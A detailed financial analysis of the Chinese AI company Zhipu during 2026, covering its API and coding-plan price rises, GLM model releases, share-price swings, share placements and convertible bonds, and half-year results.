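Zhipu's overall margin fell from 56.3% to 41.0%, even though its cloud margin rose, because the on-premise margin fell from 66.0% to 48.8% and lower-margin cloud services made up a larger share of revenue. Zhipu attributed the on-premise decline to the extra staff and other resources it needed to deliver what customers asked for.

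Zhipu also reported more than 242,000 paying developers on the coding plan. The figure appears in a review of 2025, but Dolphin Research dates it to March 2026 in its notes on the earnings call. If all of them had paid the old Chinese Lite price of 40 yuan a month, they would have brought in about RMB116 million a year. That is close to the RMB100 million in annual recurring revenue the press reported for the plan in January, so many of these customers were probably on the cheapest tier or still on a discount.

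### Pricing power and an admitted shortage

In the results, Zhipu presented February's price rise as proof of its technology's value. It said that selling more at a higher price showed the market moving away from a "blind price war". Its formula for the commercial value of AI was the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use, and it concluded that "whoever controls the upper bound holds the pricing power".

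API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025, and Mo and Chen quote chief executive Zhang Peng as saying the volume of API requests had risen 400% in the first quarter. If the average request stayed the same size, five times as many requests at 1.83 times the price would bring in about nine times as much revenue. Olivia Xu, the JPMorgan analyst who had recommended the shares in February, took the 83% increase as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability.

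It was odd for Zhipu to credit reliability five weeks after it had offered refunds for poor access. In the same document, Zhipu said that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February, and described a "computing power panic" among customers. That shortage could therefore account for much of the 83%.

The growth in requests shows that Zhipu did more than raise prices on a fixed amount of computing power. It must have added capacity or used its chips more efficiently, and customers bought the extra supply at the higher price. But this happened during the OpenClaw craze, which increased demand for tokens from every provider. Zhipu said OpenClaw had set off a "token consumption frenzy". Its Claw Plan, a separate subscription for people running agents like OpenClaw, gained 400,000 subscribers in its first 20 days, far more than the coding plan had gained since 2025.

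The results therefore support JPMorgan's claim that customers would pay more, but they don't show whether customers were paying for GLM-5 in particular, which could only become clear once the shortage ended. Zhang told Mo and Chen that GLM models now ran as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading foreign ones, but this would not end the shortage if demand grew faster than capacity. According to Dolphin Research, Zhipu was also starting to explore deals in which overseas companies would run its closed models on their own machines and share the revenue from each call with Zhipu.

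### GLM-5.1 and the April price rise

On Wednesday 8 April Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.1 and raised its prices again. The company said the model could work on a single task for eight hours, planning, testing and changing its approach without help. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reported a 10% rise, based on OpenRouter prices, while Wallstreetcn reported 8% to 17%. AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun* said the rise covered input tokens, output tokens and cloud usage. These are API charges, not subscription fees.

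*GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead puts the API increase at about 40% and says that coding plans had roughly doubled in price. The API figures differ because Wallstreetcn compared GLM-5.1 with GLM-5 Turbo, a version for OpenClaw-style agents that Zhipu had released in March, while the DeepLearning.AI article compared it with the original GLM-5.

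| Overseas prices, US dollars | February 2026 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, million input tokens | 1.00 | 1.40 | +40% |
| API, million cached input tokens | 0.20 | 0.26 | +30% |
| API, million output tokens | 3.20 | 4.40 | +37.5% |
| Lite, per quarter | 27.00 | 48.60 | +80% |
| Max, per quarter | 216.00 | 432.00 | +100% |

The February API prices are for GLM-5, and the April prices are for GLM-5.1. The range of 8% to 17% fits increases from GLM-5 Turbo prices of about $1.20 for input, $0.24 for cached input and $4.00 for output. If those were the starting prices, uncached input rose 17%, cached input 8% and output 10%.

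A million tokens of agent work cost about $0.33 on GLM-5.1, about 32% more than the $0.25 on GLM-5, based on the token mix used earlier to estimate GLM-5's costs, which was mostly cached input. CnTechPost and Wallstreetcn both noted that Zhipu's coding price was now close to that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and CnTechPost specified that this was the price of cached tokens. New input still cost far less on GLM-5.1 than on Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 4.6, at $1.40 against $5 per million tokens.

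Wallstreetcn's description of the April rise as smaller than February's was accurate for API customers moving from GLM-5 Turbo, but new overseas subscribers to the coding plan faced a much larger increase. PG confirms the quarterly price of $48.60 for Lite and gives a monthly price of $18, up from $10 in February and $6 before that. Anthropic's cheapest paid plan cost $20, so Lite had lost most of its price advantage within about two months. In return, Lite subscribers could now use GLM-5.1, whereas in February Zhipu had limited them to GLM-4.7.

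The model had improved, but the size of the gain depends on the test. In Zhipu's own run of SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software problems, GLM-5.1 solved 58.4%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index it scored 51, one point more than GLM-5 had in February. That is a small gain for API prices 30% to 40% higher, although a broad index may not measure what customers with very long coding tasks were paying for.

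The shares rose by nearly 19% at one point on 8 April. The model and the price rise again came out together, so their effects are as hard to separate as they were in February. By 29 April the shares had traded as high as HK$1,078, according to Stock Analysis, and they closed at HK$800 on 28 April.

Existing subscribers soon lost their exemption too. From 30 April Zhipu stopped automatically renewing the plans without a weekly limit that customers had bought before the February changes. PG reports that Zhipu offered these customers two free months of the equivalent current plan, then half off the new price for a limited time. At that discount, Lite cost $9 a month, 50% more than the old regular price of $6. Ending the old plans also meant that the heavy users who were most expensive to serve could no longer keep a plan without a weekly limit.

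### Price rises at other Chinese companies

Zhipu moved early, but others soon followed.

| Company | Announced | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 12 February | Coding plan up by at least 30%; higher API prices with GLM-5 |
| Tencent | 11 March | Free public testing of large models to end |
| Alibaba | 18 March | AI computing up 5% to 34%, a storage service up 30%, from 18 April |
| Baidu | 18 March | AI computing up 5% to 30%, a storage service up about 30%, from 18 April |
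| Zhipu | 8 April | API prices for GLM-5.1 up 8% to 17% on GLM-5 Turbo |
| Tencent | 9 April | Higher fees for computing services |

Caixin Global's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) gives the date of Tencent's first move. Jiemian's *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs* adds that Tencent began charging by use for its agent-building platform, which raised the price of some models by more than 400%. According to Yicai Global's *China's Baidu to Raise AI Computing, Services Prices by Up to 30%*, Amazon and Google had also announced higher cloud prices since January.

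Most of these increases were for a different product from Zhipu's. Alibaba's largest rises, for example, applied to the use of particular computing cards, including its own Zhenwu 810E, TrendForce reports. Zhipu's cost of sales more than tripled in 2025, mainly because of computing fees. Higher cloud prices would add to its costs if it rented from these companies or from suppliers that also raised their prices. Tencent's agent platform is a closer comparison because its customers pay to use models.

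Alibaba cited higher supply costs as well as strong demand. Tencent's April increase also followed a rise in hardware costs, according to CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026). Tencent let existing customers keep their old prices only until their next renewal, while Zhipu's existing subscribers had kept theirs through renewals until the end of April.

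Companies with very different models all raised their prices within two months, so Zhipu did not need a uniquely good model to raise its own. The size of its increases is harder to attribute to the market. The price of its Lite plan abroad had tripled by April, while Alibaba and Baidu raised their computing prices by at most about a third. Some of that gap is due to Zhipu's low starting prices.

The Wire China attributes the price increases across the industry to rising costs. It argues that AI companies may struggle to do what Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars did, which was to cut prices by producing more at a lower cost per unit. In its 2025 accounts, however, Zhipu credited economies of scale for part of the improvement in its cloud margin. But it achieved that margin before the shortage began, when it faced less competition for the chips it needed to add computing power.

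## May to December 2026: record high, share sales and a reworked subscription

Zhipu's shares closed GLM-5's launch week at about HK$485. They traded at six times that price one morning in June, but by 7 December they had fallen to about 30% below the launch-week close.

| Date | Price (HK$) | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 1,993, day's high | – |
| 12 June | 1,097 at the close | Lock-ups due to end in July |
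| 22 June | 2,980, day's high; 2,410 at the close | GLM-5.2 |
| 31 August | about 1,195 at the close | Half-year accounts |
| 11 September | about 793 at the close | Last session before a large share sale |
| 14 September | 721 at the close | First session after the announcement |
| 9 October | 641.50 at the close | – |
| 29 October | about 532 at the close | – |
| 19 November | about 360 at the close | Anthropic's stock market debut that week |
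| 23 November | about 340 at the close | GLM-5.4 released that evening |
| 7 December | about 344 at the close | – |

Each closing price marked "about" is calculated from a later quote and its percentage change. The last one uses a quote of HK$395.20, up 15%, from *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026), which 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese-language service, published on the morning of 8 December.

### GLM-5.2 and the June record

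Zhipu's shares were already far above their February level before GLM-5.2 appeared. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports a high of HK$1,993 on 28 May, which valued the company at more than HK$880 billion. By 12 June the shares had fallen 45%, closing at HK$1,097. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) links the slide to the approaching end of lock-ups. It also mentions a broker's note about money moving into very large new listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June.

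Subscribers on every tier of the coding plan could use GLM-5.2 from Saturday 13 June, according to Lushbinary's *GLM 5.2 API Pricing* (2026). On Monday 15 June, Zhipu's shares rose by more than 32%, while MiniMax's rose by just over 7%. On the morning of 22 June, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 42% and reached HK$2,980. Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) reports that the model then ranked second on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk had estimated on X that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 early in 2027, and Tang Jie had replied that it "won't take that long".

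By the close, the shares had lost almost two-thirds of the morning's gain. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) reports a closing price of HK$2,410 and puts it about 2,400% above the offer price. It was actually about 1,970% above. The larger figure is close to the gain at the day's high, which was 2,465%.

Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) dates the record to 26 June, but this must be wrong, because Feng's article with the HK$2,980 price appeared at 10:32 on 22 June. The shares fell by more than 10% on 26 June, according to a headline linked from *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

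June is a useful comparison with February because Zhipu released a model without raising the subscription price. remio, a software company that reviewed the plan on its blog, puts the overseas price of Max at $160 a month from April, and Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools, found the same price on 3 July. The shares still rose by 120% between the closes of 12 and 22 June, slightly less than in GLM-5's launch week, so a gain of that size did not require a price increase. The gain can't be attributed to the model alone either, because part of it reversed the previous fortnight's fall, and as few shares were tradable as in February.

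### The end of the cornerstone lock-up

About 17.4 million shares could trade in February. Another 25.7 million, held by cornerstone investors, became tradable when their lock-up ended on 8 July. Caixin reported that the shares rose 13% that day, although the release should have lowered the price if a shortage of shares had been holding it up. The whole market was strong, with the Hang Seng Index up 3% and Alibaba up 12%.

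Caixin also reported that investors with nearly 70% of the released shares had said they would hold them long term. If they did so, only about 8 million more shares became available for sale. The release date had been public since January, so anyone worried about it could have sold beforehand, as some investors probably did in early June. The rise on 8 July is therefore weak evidence against the view that the small float had magnified the earlier gains. The shares fell by about 9% during trading on both 10 and 14 July.

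### Two placements and a convertible bond

In July, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion in a placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors. On 13 September it announced another placement, of 21.97 million shares at HK$714 each, which raised HK$15.7 billion. Yicai Global reports that Zhipu also sold about RMB20.1 billion of convertible bonds. The bonds pay no interest and mature on 16 September 2027. Until then, holders may exchange them for new shares at an initial price of HK$892.50.

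Zhipu's share return for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 263,059,605 H shares and 224,528,485 unlisted shares. These figures can be used to work out the dilution, which is the fall in each existing holder's percentage of the company when it issues new shares. Zhipu had 221,314,605 H shares in February, so the two placements added 41,745,000. The September placement accounted for 21.97 million of these, which leaves about 19.78 million for July.

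| | New shares | Total shares | Stake of a holder who had 1% in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | – | 445,843,090 | 1.00% |
| After the July placement | about 19.78 million | about 465.6 million | 0.96% |
| After the September placement | about 21.97 million | 487,588,090 | 0.91% |
| If all the bonds convert | 26,365,026 | 513,953,116 | 0.87% |

Google Finance's *Z.AI Co Ltd* supports the July figure. On 9 October it still showed 241.09 million shares outstanding, the number of H shares in issue between the two placements.

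On these numbers, buyers in July paid nearly HK$1,590 a share. By 7 December they were down about 78%, and September's buyers were down about 52%. But the high price helped the company. At HK$203, the price before the February surge, it would have had to issue about 155 million shares to raise the same HK$31.4 billion.

Existing holders lose money when a company sells new shares below the market price. Their smaller percentage stake is not in itself a loss, because the company receives cash for the new shares. In September the discount was about 10%, on new shares equal to 4.5% of the enlarged total. Averaging the old shares at HK$793 with the new ones at HK$714 gives about HK$789, so the discount should have cost existing holders about HK$4 a share. But on Monday 14 September the price fell by HK$72, to HK$721.

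Most of that day's fall must have had another cause. Perhaps few investors would pay much more than HK$714 when others had just bought at that price. Zhipu had also disclosed that it had spent all the money from its January listing and nearly 35% of the July placement, and that costs had risen faster than it expected, according to Yicai Global. That part of the July money is about RMB9.4 billion, more than four times Zhipu's research and development expenses for the first half of the year. Some of it may have gone on equipment or advance payments for computing, which would not all appear as an expense at once.

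JPMorgan had expected Zhipu to need about RMB5 billion of outside funding in 2026. Zhipu had raised about RMB61 billion by September, excluding its January listing. It may have raised more than it needed while investors were willing to pay, but it had already spent much more than RMB5 billion.

The bonds may never become shares. Conversion is worthwhile only if the share price rises above HK$892.50, about 160% more than the current HK$344. If it stays below that level, existing holders avoid that dilution, but Zhipu must repay the bonds in cash in September 2027. The company had RMB4.0 billion of cash and cash equivalents at the end of June, before it received the money from these sales.

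### The fall to December

By the close on 14 September, the shares had fallen 76% from their record. The September share sale explains little of this, because the shares were already down 73% before Zhipu announced it. They fell by a third in the two weeks after the half-year accounts, which investors had at first liked. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports a 2.9% gain to HK$1,230 by midday on 1 September.

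Zhipu's shares were quoted at HK$491.40 on 30 October (第一财经, *智谱一度跌超10%*, 2026), slightly below the record of HK$496 they set on the Friday of GLM-5's launch week. They continued to fall with other AI shares and reached a new low for the slide on 13 November, when Zhipu fell by more than 10%, MiniMax by more than 8% and the Hang Seng Tech Index by 3% (曾, *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！*, 2026).

One explanation given in February for the surge was that investors had hardly any other listed AI developers to buy. That became much less true in the week of 16 November, when Anthropic listed in New York. Anthropic was worth nearly US$1.5 trillion at its first-day high, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. On 20 November Zhipu's shares were down about 10% at HK$323.60. American share indices had also just fallen by more than 2%, so it's impossible to say how much of Zhipu's fall was due to Anthropic's listing.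 Most of the longer slide in Zhipu's shares had happened before Anthropic listed.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on the evening of 23 November. The next morning the shares rose by 15%, but they were down 3.17% by 11:17, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). New flagship models had kept the price up for days in February and June, but this gain, which may have been a response to GLM-5.4, lasted less than two hours.

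The swings after that were as large as any in the spring. The shares fell more than 11% during trading on 25 November, then rose more than 12% on the 26th and more than 20% on the 27th. 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%* reports another early jump on 4 December. 盖 (2026) reported in *全线上涨，腾讯、阿里、美团、小米等齐涨！MINIMAX涨近12%，智谱跌超5%* that Zhipu fell more than 5% on 7 December while MiniMax gained nearly 12%. After these two weeks, Zhipu's closing price was within about HK$4 of its 23 November close.

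On the morning of 8 December, Zhipu's shares were within HK$5 of HK$400, JPMorgan's first price target for the end of 2026. The target had looked far too low for most of the year.

### The price-to-sales ratio in June and December

The two ratios calculated for February need newer revenue figures for June and December. In June, the last full year and the latest twelve months in the accounts were both 2025, when revenue was RMB724.3 million. By December, the latest twelve months ran to 30 June 2026, with revenue of RMB1,487 million.

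| | Offer price, January | 13 February close | 22 June high | 22 June close | 7 December close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, HK$ | 116.20 | about 485 | 2,980 | 2,410 | about 344 |
| Market capitalisation, HK$ billion | 52 | 216 | 1,329 | 1,074 | 168 |
| Market capitalisation, RMB billion | 46 | 192 | 1,143 | 924 | 144 |
| Ratio to last full year's revenue | about 150 | about 615 | about 1,580 | about 1,275 | about 200 |
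| Ratio to latest twelve months' revenue | about 100 | about 420 | about 1,580 | about 1,275 | about 97 |

The first two columns use RMB0.89 to the Hong Kong dollar, and the others use RMB0.86, the rate implied by the terms of the September bonds.

In December, Zhipu traded at about the same multiple of its latest twelve months' revenue as at its offer price. The share price had nearly tripled and there were 9% more shares, but revenue had more than tripled. In effect, sales growth accounted for the whole rise in the share price since the listing, and the shares no longer traded at the higher multiples investors had paid in February and June.

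Investors who bought at the February close were right about Zhipu's growth but lost money because the shares' multiple of expected sales fell. At 75 times expected 2027 sales, the multiple CICC used for MiniMax, the February price implied that Zhipu would sell about RMB2.6 billion in 2027. Zhipu sold RMB954 million in the first half of 2026, so its sales would reach RMB1.9 billion this year even if the second half were no better than the first.

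### Who may sell in January 2027

The placements also increased the number of shares that could trade. February's 17.4 million shares, the cornerstone investors' 25.7 million and the 41.7 million new ones add up to about 84.8 million, nearly five times the February float. The true figure could be lower, because some of the buyers may have promised to hold their shares.

The largest release of shares is due in early January 2027, when a one-year lock-up ends on the 178 million H shares that investors held before the listing. If all of them became available, the number of tradable shares would roughly triple, to 263 million. At HK$344 each, the newly released shares would be worth about HK$61 billion. Many of the holders bought long before the listing and may still have a large profit to take. The release would not dilute other shareholders, because these shares are already counted in the total.

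Even after the year is over, holders of the unlisted shares need approval to convert them into H shares before they can trade on the market. The number of unlisted shares was the same at the end of November as at the listing, so none had been converted.

### What became of the Shanghai plan

The second listing that Zhipu began preparing in February has not happened. On 1 June the company announced that it would apply to Shanghai's Star Market, and Yicai Global puts the intended sale at RMB15 billion. In mid-September Yicai Global still described it as a plan. Zhipu's November share return lists only H shares and unlisted shares, and the offering and the two placements account for every share issued since January, so the company had sold no shares in Shanghai by the end of November.

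The Shanghai listing plan also mattered less by then, because the two placements and the bonds had raised about four times what Zhipu hoped to raise there. An investor who bought in February expecting a mainland listing to bring in money was right that Zhipu needed it, but Zhipu raised it in Hong Kong instead.

### Subscription prices since April

remio dates the second overseas price rise to 11 April and gives monthly prices of $18 for Lite, $72 for Pro and $160 for Max. Pro had cost $30 since before the February change, so its price rose the most, by 140%. In China, remio adds, prices did not change. An undated list on token-plan.pages.dev, a site that compares coding plans, still has the February prices of 49, 149 and 469 yuan. It also gives limits in prompts, so it describes the plan as Zhipu sold it before the summer relaunch.

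Chinese customers paid 49, 149 and 469 yuan (about $7, $22 and $70) for Lite, Pro and Max. Overseas customers paid more than twice as much for Lite and Max, and more than three times as much for Pro. Zhipu raised prices in April only abroad, which suggests that the chip shortage was not the only reason for the rise. Abroad, the main comparison was with Anthropic's plans, which cost more, while in China Zhipu would have had to compete with cheaper local coding plans.

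From April, Zhipu was no longer obviously cheaper than Anthropic. Subscribers abroad paid 90%, 72% and 80% of Anthropic's price on the three tiers, up from 50%, 30% and 40% in February. In its blog post *GLM’s Coding Plan*, the software company HyScaler compares Pro with Anthropic's entry plan. With yearly payment, Pro cost $50.40 a month, about two and a half times the price of the entry plan, and HyScaler says Zhipu justified this by offering more usage.

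### The move to credits

On 30 July Zhipu replaced the plan with one that counts usage in credits, which some reports call points. In *Plan Update Announcement*, the company said the change was meant to make usage clearer and easier to predict. It stopped selling the old plans to new customers but let existing subscribers keep, renew or upgrade them. These terms were more generous than in April, when it stopped renewing the plans without a weekly limit.

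The old system had become hard to follow because the amount of quota a prompt used depended on the model and the hour. According to BigModel, a GLM-5.2 prompt counted as three prompts at peak hours and one off-peak. In February a GLM-5 prompt had counted as two off-peak, so chips were probably less scarce during those hours by the summer.

Credits measure the work more directly. 0dev's *Zhipu AI Relaunches GLM Coding Plan with Points-Based Billing* reports that new input, cached input, output and calls to outside tools use credits. The tool calls go through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Weekend use is charged at off-peak rates.

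| Overseas plan | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $18 | $72 | $160 |
| Price per month, paid yearly | $12.60 | $50.40 | $112 |
| Credits per five hours | 2,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| Credits per week | 10,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Zhipu was still advertising the $18 starting price after it added GLM-5.3 to the plan in August. The Pro, Max and yearly prices are from shortly before the relaunch. Amplifying confirmed on 13 November that the tiers differ in their weekly credits.

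Each tier's weekly allowance still equals five full five-hour allowances. Max now offers 14 times Lite's usage, down from 20, while Pro offers six times, up from five. Max is therefore a worse bargain relative to Lite than it was, and the customers most likely to use up its allowance are the ones who cost Zhipu the most to serve.

Credits tie the allowance to usage. For example, at invented rates in the same proportions as GLM-5's API prices, a million new input tokens would use 100 credits, a million cached input tokens 20, and a million output tokens 320. With the same mix of tokens as in the earlier cost estimate, a million tokens would use about 25 credits.

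| One request to a coding agent | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20 | 100 |
| Tokens processed | 685,000 | 9.4 million |
| Old plan, as advertised | 1 prompt | 1 prompt |
| Credits | about 17 | about 233 |
| Tasks in a five-hour Lite allowance, old plan | 80 | 80 |
| Tasks in a five-hour Lite allowance, credits | about 118 | about 8 |

The subscriber with short tasks gains, and the one with long tasks loses most of the advertised allowance. The actual loss may be smaller, because jia.je's tests in January suggested that Zhipu was already enforcing a hidden token limit behind the prompt count. Credits make a token limit explicit and charge different rates for different kinds of token.

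They also give subscribers a reason to choose an efficient agent. If a badly designed agent broke the cache, the long task would use about 950 credits, nearly half of Lite's five-hour allowance. If the plan counted only prompts, Zhipu would have paid for the wasted computation.

Customers still pay a flat monthly fee however many credits they use, but Zhipu now has a firmer limit on how much its heaviest users can cost it.

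### August: no more rationing

In August Zhipu opened the coding plan to all users, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's half-year results announcement. That seems to have ended the limits on new subscriptions that began in January. It also allowed a test that was missing in the spring, because if the price held when anyone could subscribe, scarcity alone could not explain it.

The overseas Lite price stayed at $18 after the opening, compared with $10 after the February rise and $6 before it. 0dev mentions discounts of up to 30% until 15 August, but customers who paid yearly were already saving 30% before the relaunch, so this may not have been a new discount.

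This supports the view that Zhipu could charge more because its models had improved, though it doesn't prove it. Zhipu kept its peak-hour rates, so capacity was still tight at busy times. The product had also changed three times since February. A customer paying $18 in August got GLM-5.3, while one paying $10 in February was limited to GLM-4.7.

In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price and said Flash was the better model. Zhipu could charge a high price for its newest model, but two months later it was selling the same ability for much less. It can therefore keep charging high prices only as long as it keeps releasing better models.

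### The half-year accounts

In the results published on 31 August, the accounts stop on 30 June, but some of the most impressive figures on prices and usage run to the date of the announcement.

| Figure | Period |
|---|---|
| Revenue of RMB953.9 million, up 399.7% on a year earlier | Half-year to 30 June |
| API and platform revenue of RMB825.2 million | Half-year to 30 June |
| API and platform gross margin of 24.6% | Half-year to 30 June |
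| Net loss of RMB2,072 million | Half-year to 30 June |
| Average API price up about 101% | Start of the year to 31 August |
| Platform token use up more than 40 times | Start of the year to 31 August |
| Coding Plan use up more than 23 times | Start of the year to 31 August |
| Inference cost per token down 80% | From the start of the year, no end date given |

JPMorgan's February growth forecast now looks cautious. The bank expected revenue to grow by 127% a year, which would mean about RMB1.64 billion for 2026, and Zhipu had earned nearly 60% of that by June. JPMorgan correctly predicted growth in the cloud business but was less accurate about the on-premise business, which it expected to profit from customers who would find it hard to leave. On-premise revenue fell by 20.5% to RMB128.7 million, and some of those customers moved to Zhipu's cloud service.

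Zhipu's net loss was 12.1% smaller than a year earlier only because an accounting charge on earlier investors' special rights fell almost to zero. Its adjusted loss, which excludes that charge and the cost of staff shares, grew, also by 12.1%, to RMB1,964 million.

The gross margin is the most useful figure for judging the price rises. Zhipu compares its 24.6% margin for the first half of 2026 with 18.9% for the whole of 2025. But the margin had already reached about 22% in the second half of 2025, so it has improved by between two and three percentage points since the price rises began. API prices had risen 83% by the end of March.

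If the cost of serving each token had stayed the same, a rise like that should have lifted the margin much more. The small gain fits the prediction that a company rationing scarce chips would spend most of its extra income on renting more of them. Zhipu's cost of sales rose by 635%, faster than its revenue, and the company attributed the increase mainly to computing fees.

The 80% fall in cost per token is hard to reconcile with this. In the second half of 2025, the platform spent about RMB78 on direct costs for every RMB100 of revenue. If prices doubled, costs fell by 80% and nothing else changed, the margin would be over 90%. The saving probably came after June or applied to only part of the traffic. Zhipu credits it to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and the company first served very heavy traffic entirely on such chips in August, with GLM-5.3-Flash. The mix of tokens may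 also have changed, since agents reuse a lot of cheap cached input.

If the 40-fold rise in platform use includes Zhipu's anonymous test of GLM-5.3-Flash, it is weak evidence of paying demand. The model, tested before its release under the name Ox-Alpha, processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. GLM-5, tested the same way as Pony Alpha, had processed about 40 billion on its first day.

The 101% price increase reflects more than one decision. Most of it had come by the end of March, around the launch of GLM-5. The later rise was only about 10%, although GLM-5.1 cost 30% to 40% more than GLM-5 in April, so many customers must have stayed with cheaper models.

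None of this isolates the effect of February's subscription price rise. Zhipu reports subscription and API revenue together. The first six weeks of the half-year came before the rise, and existing subscribers kept their old price until the end of April. New customers abroad faced a second rise that month. Coding Plan use doesn't measure revenue either, because subscribers on a flat fee can use far more without paying more.

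The subscription was probably too small at first for the price rise to add much revenue. In January it had annual recurring revenue of about RMB100 million, so a 30% rise for every subscriber would have added RMB15 million in half a year. API and platform revenue was RMB664 million higher than in the previous half, so the February rise for existing subscribers could explain about 2% of the increase. The rise could have contributed more through subscribers who joined later at the higher price, but the accounts do not show how many there were.

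The platform continued to grow in the autumn. It had 7.4 million registered users at the end of August, and on 17 November 证券时报 reported that it had more than 10 million developers. The same report cited figures from Databricks, an American data company, that put GLM models' share of tokens among open-weight models at over 60% at the start of that month. Zhipu's shares lost about 70% of their value between the end of August and 19 November.
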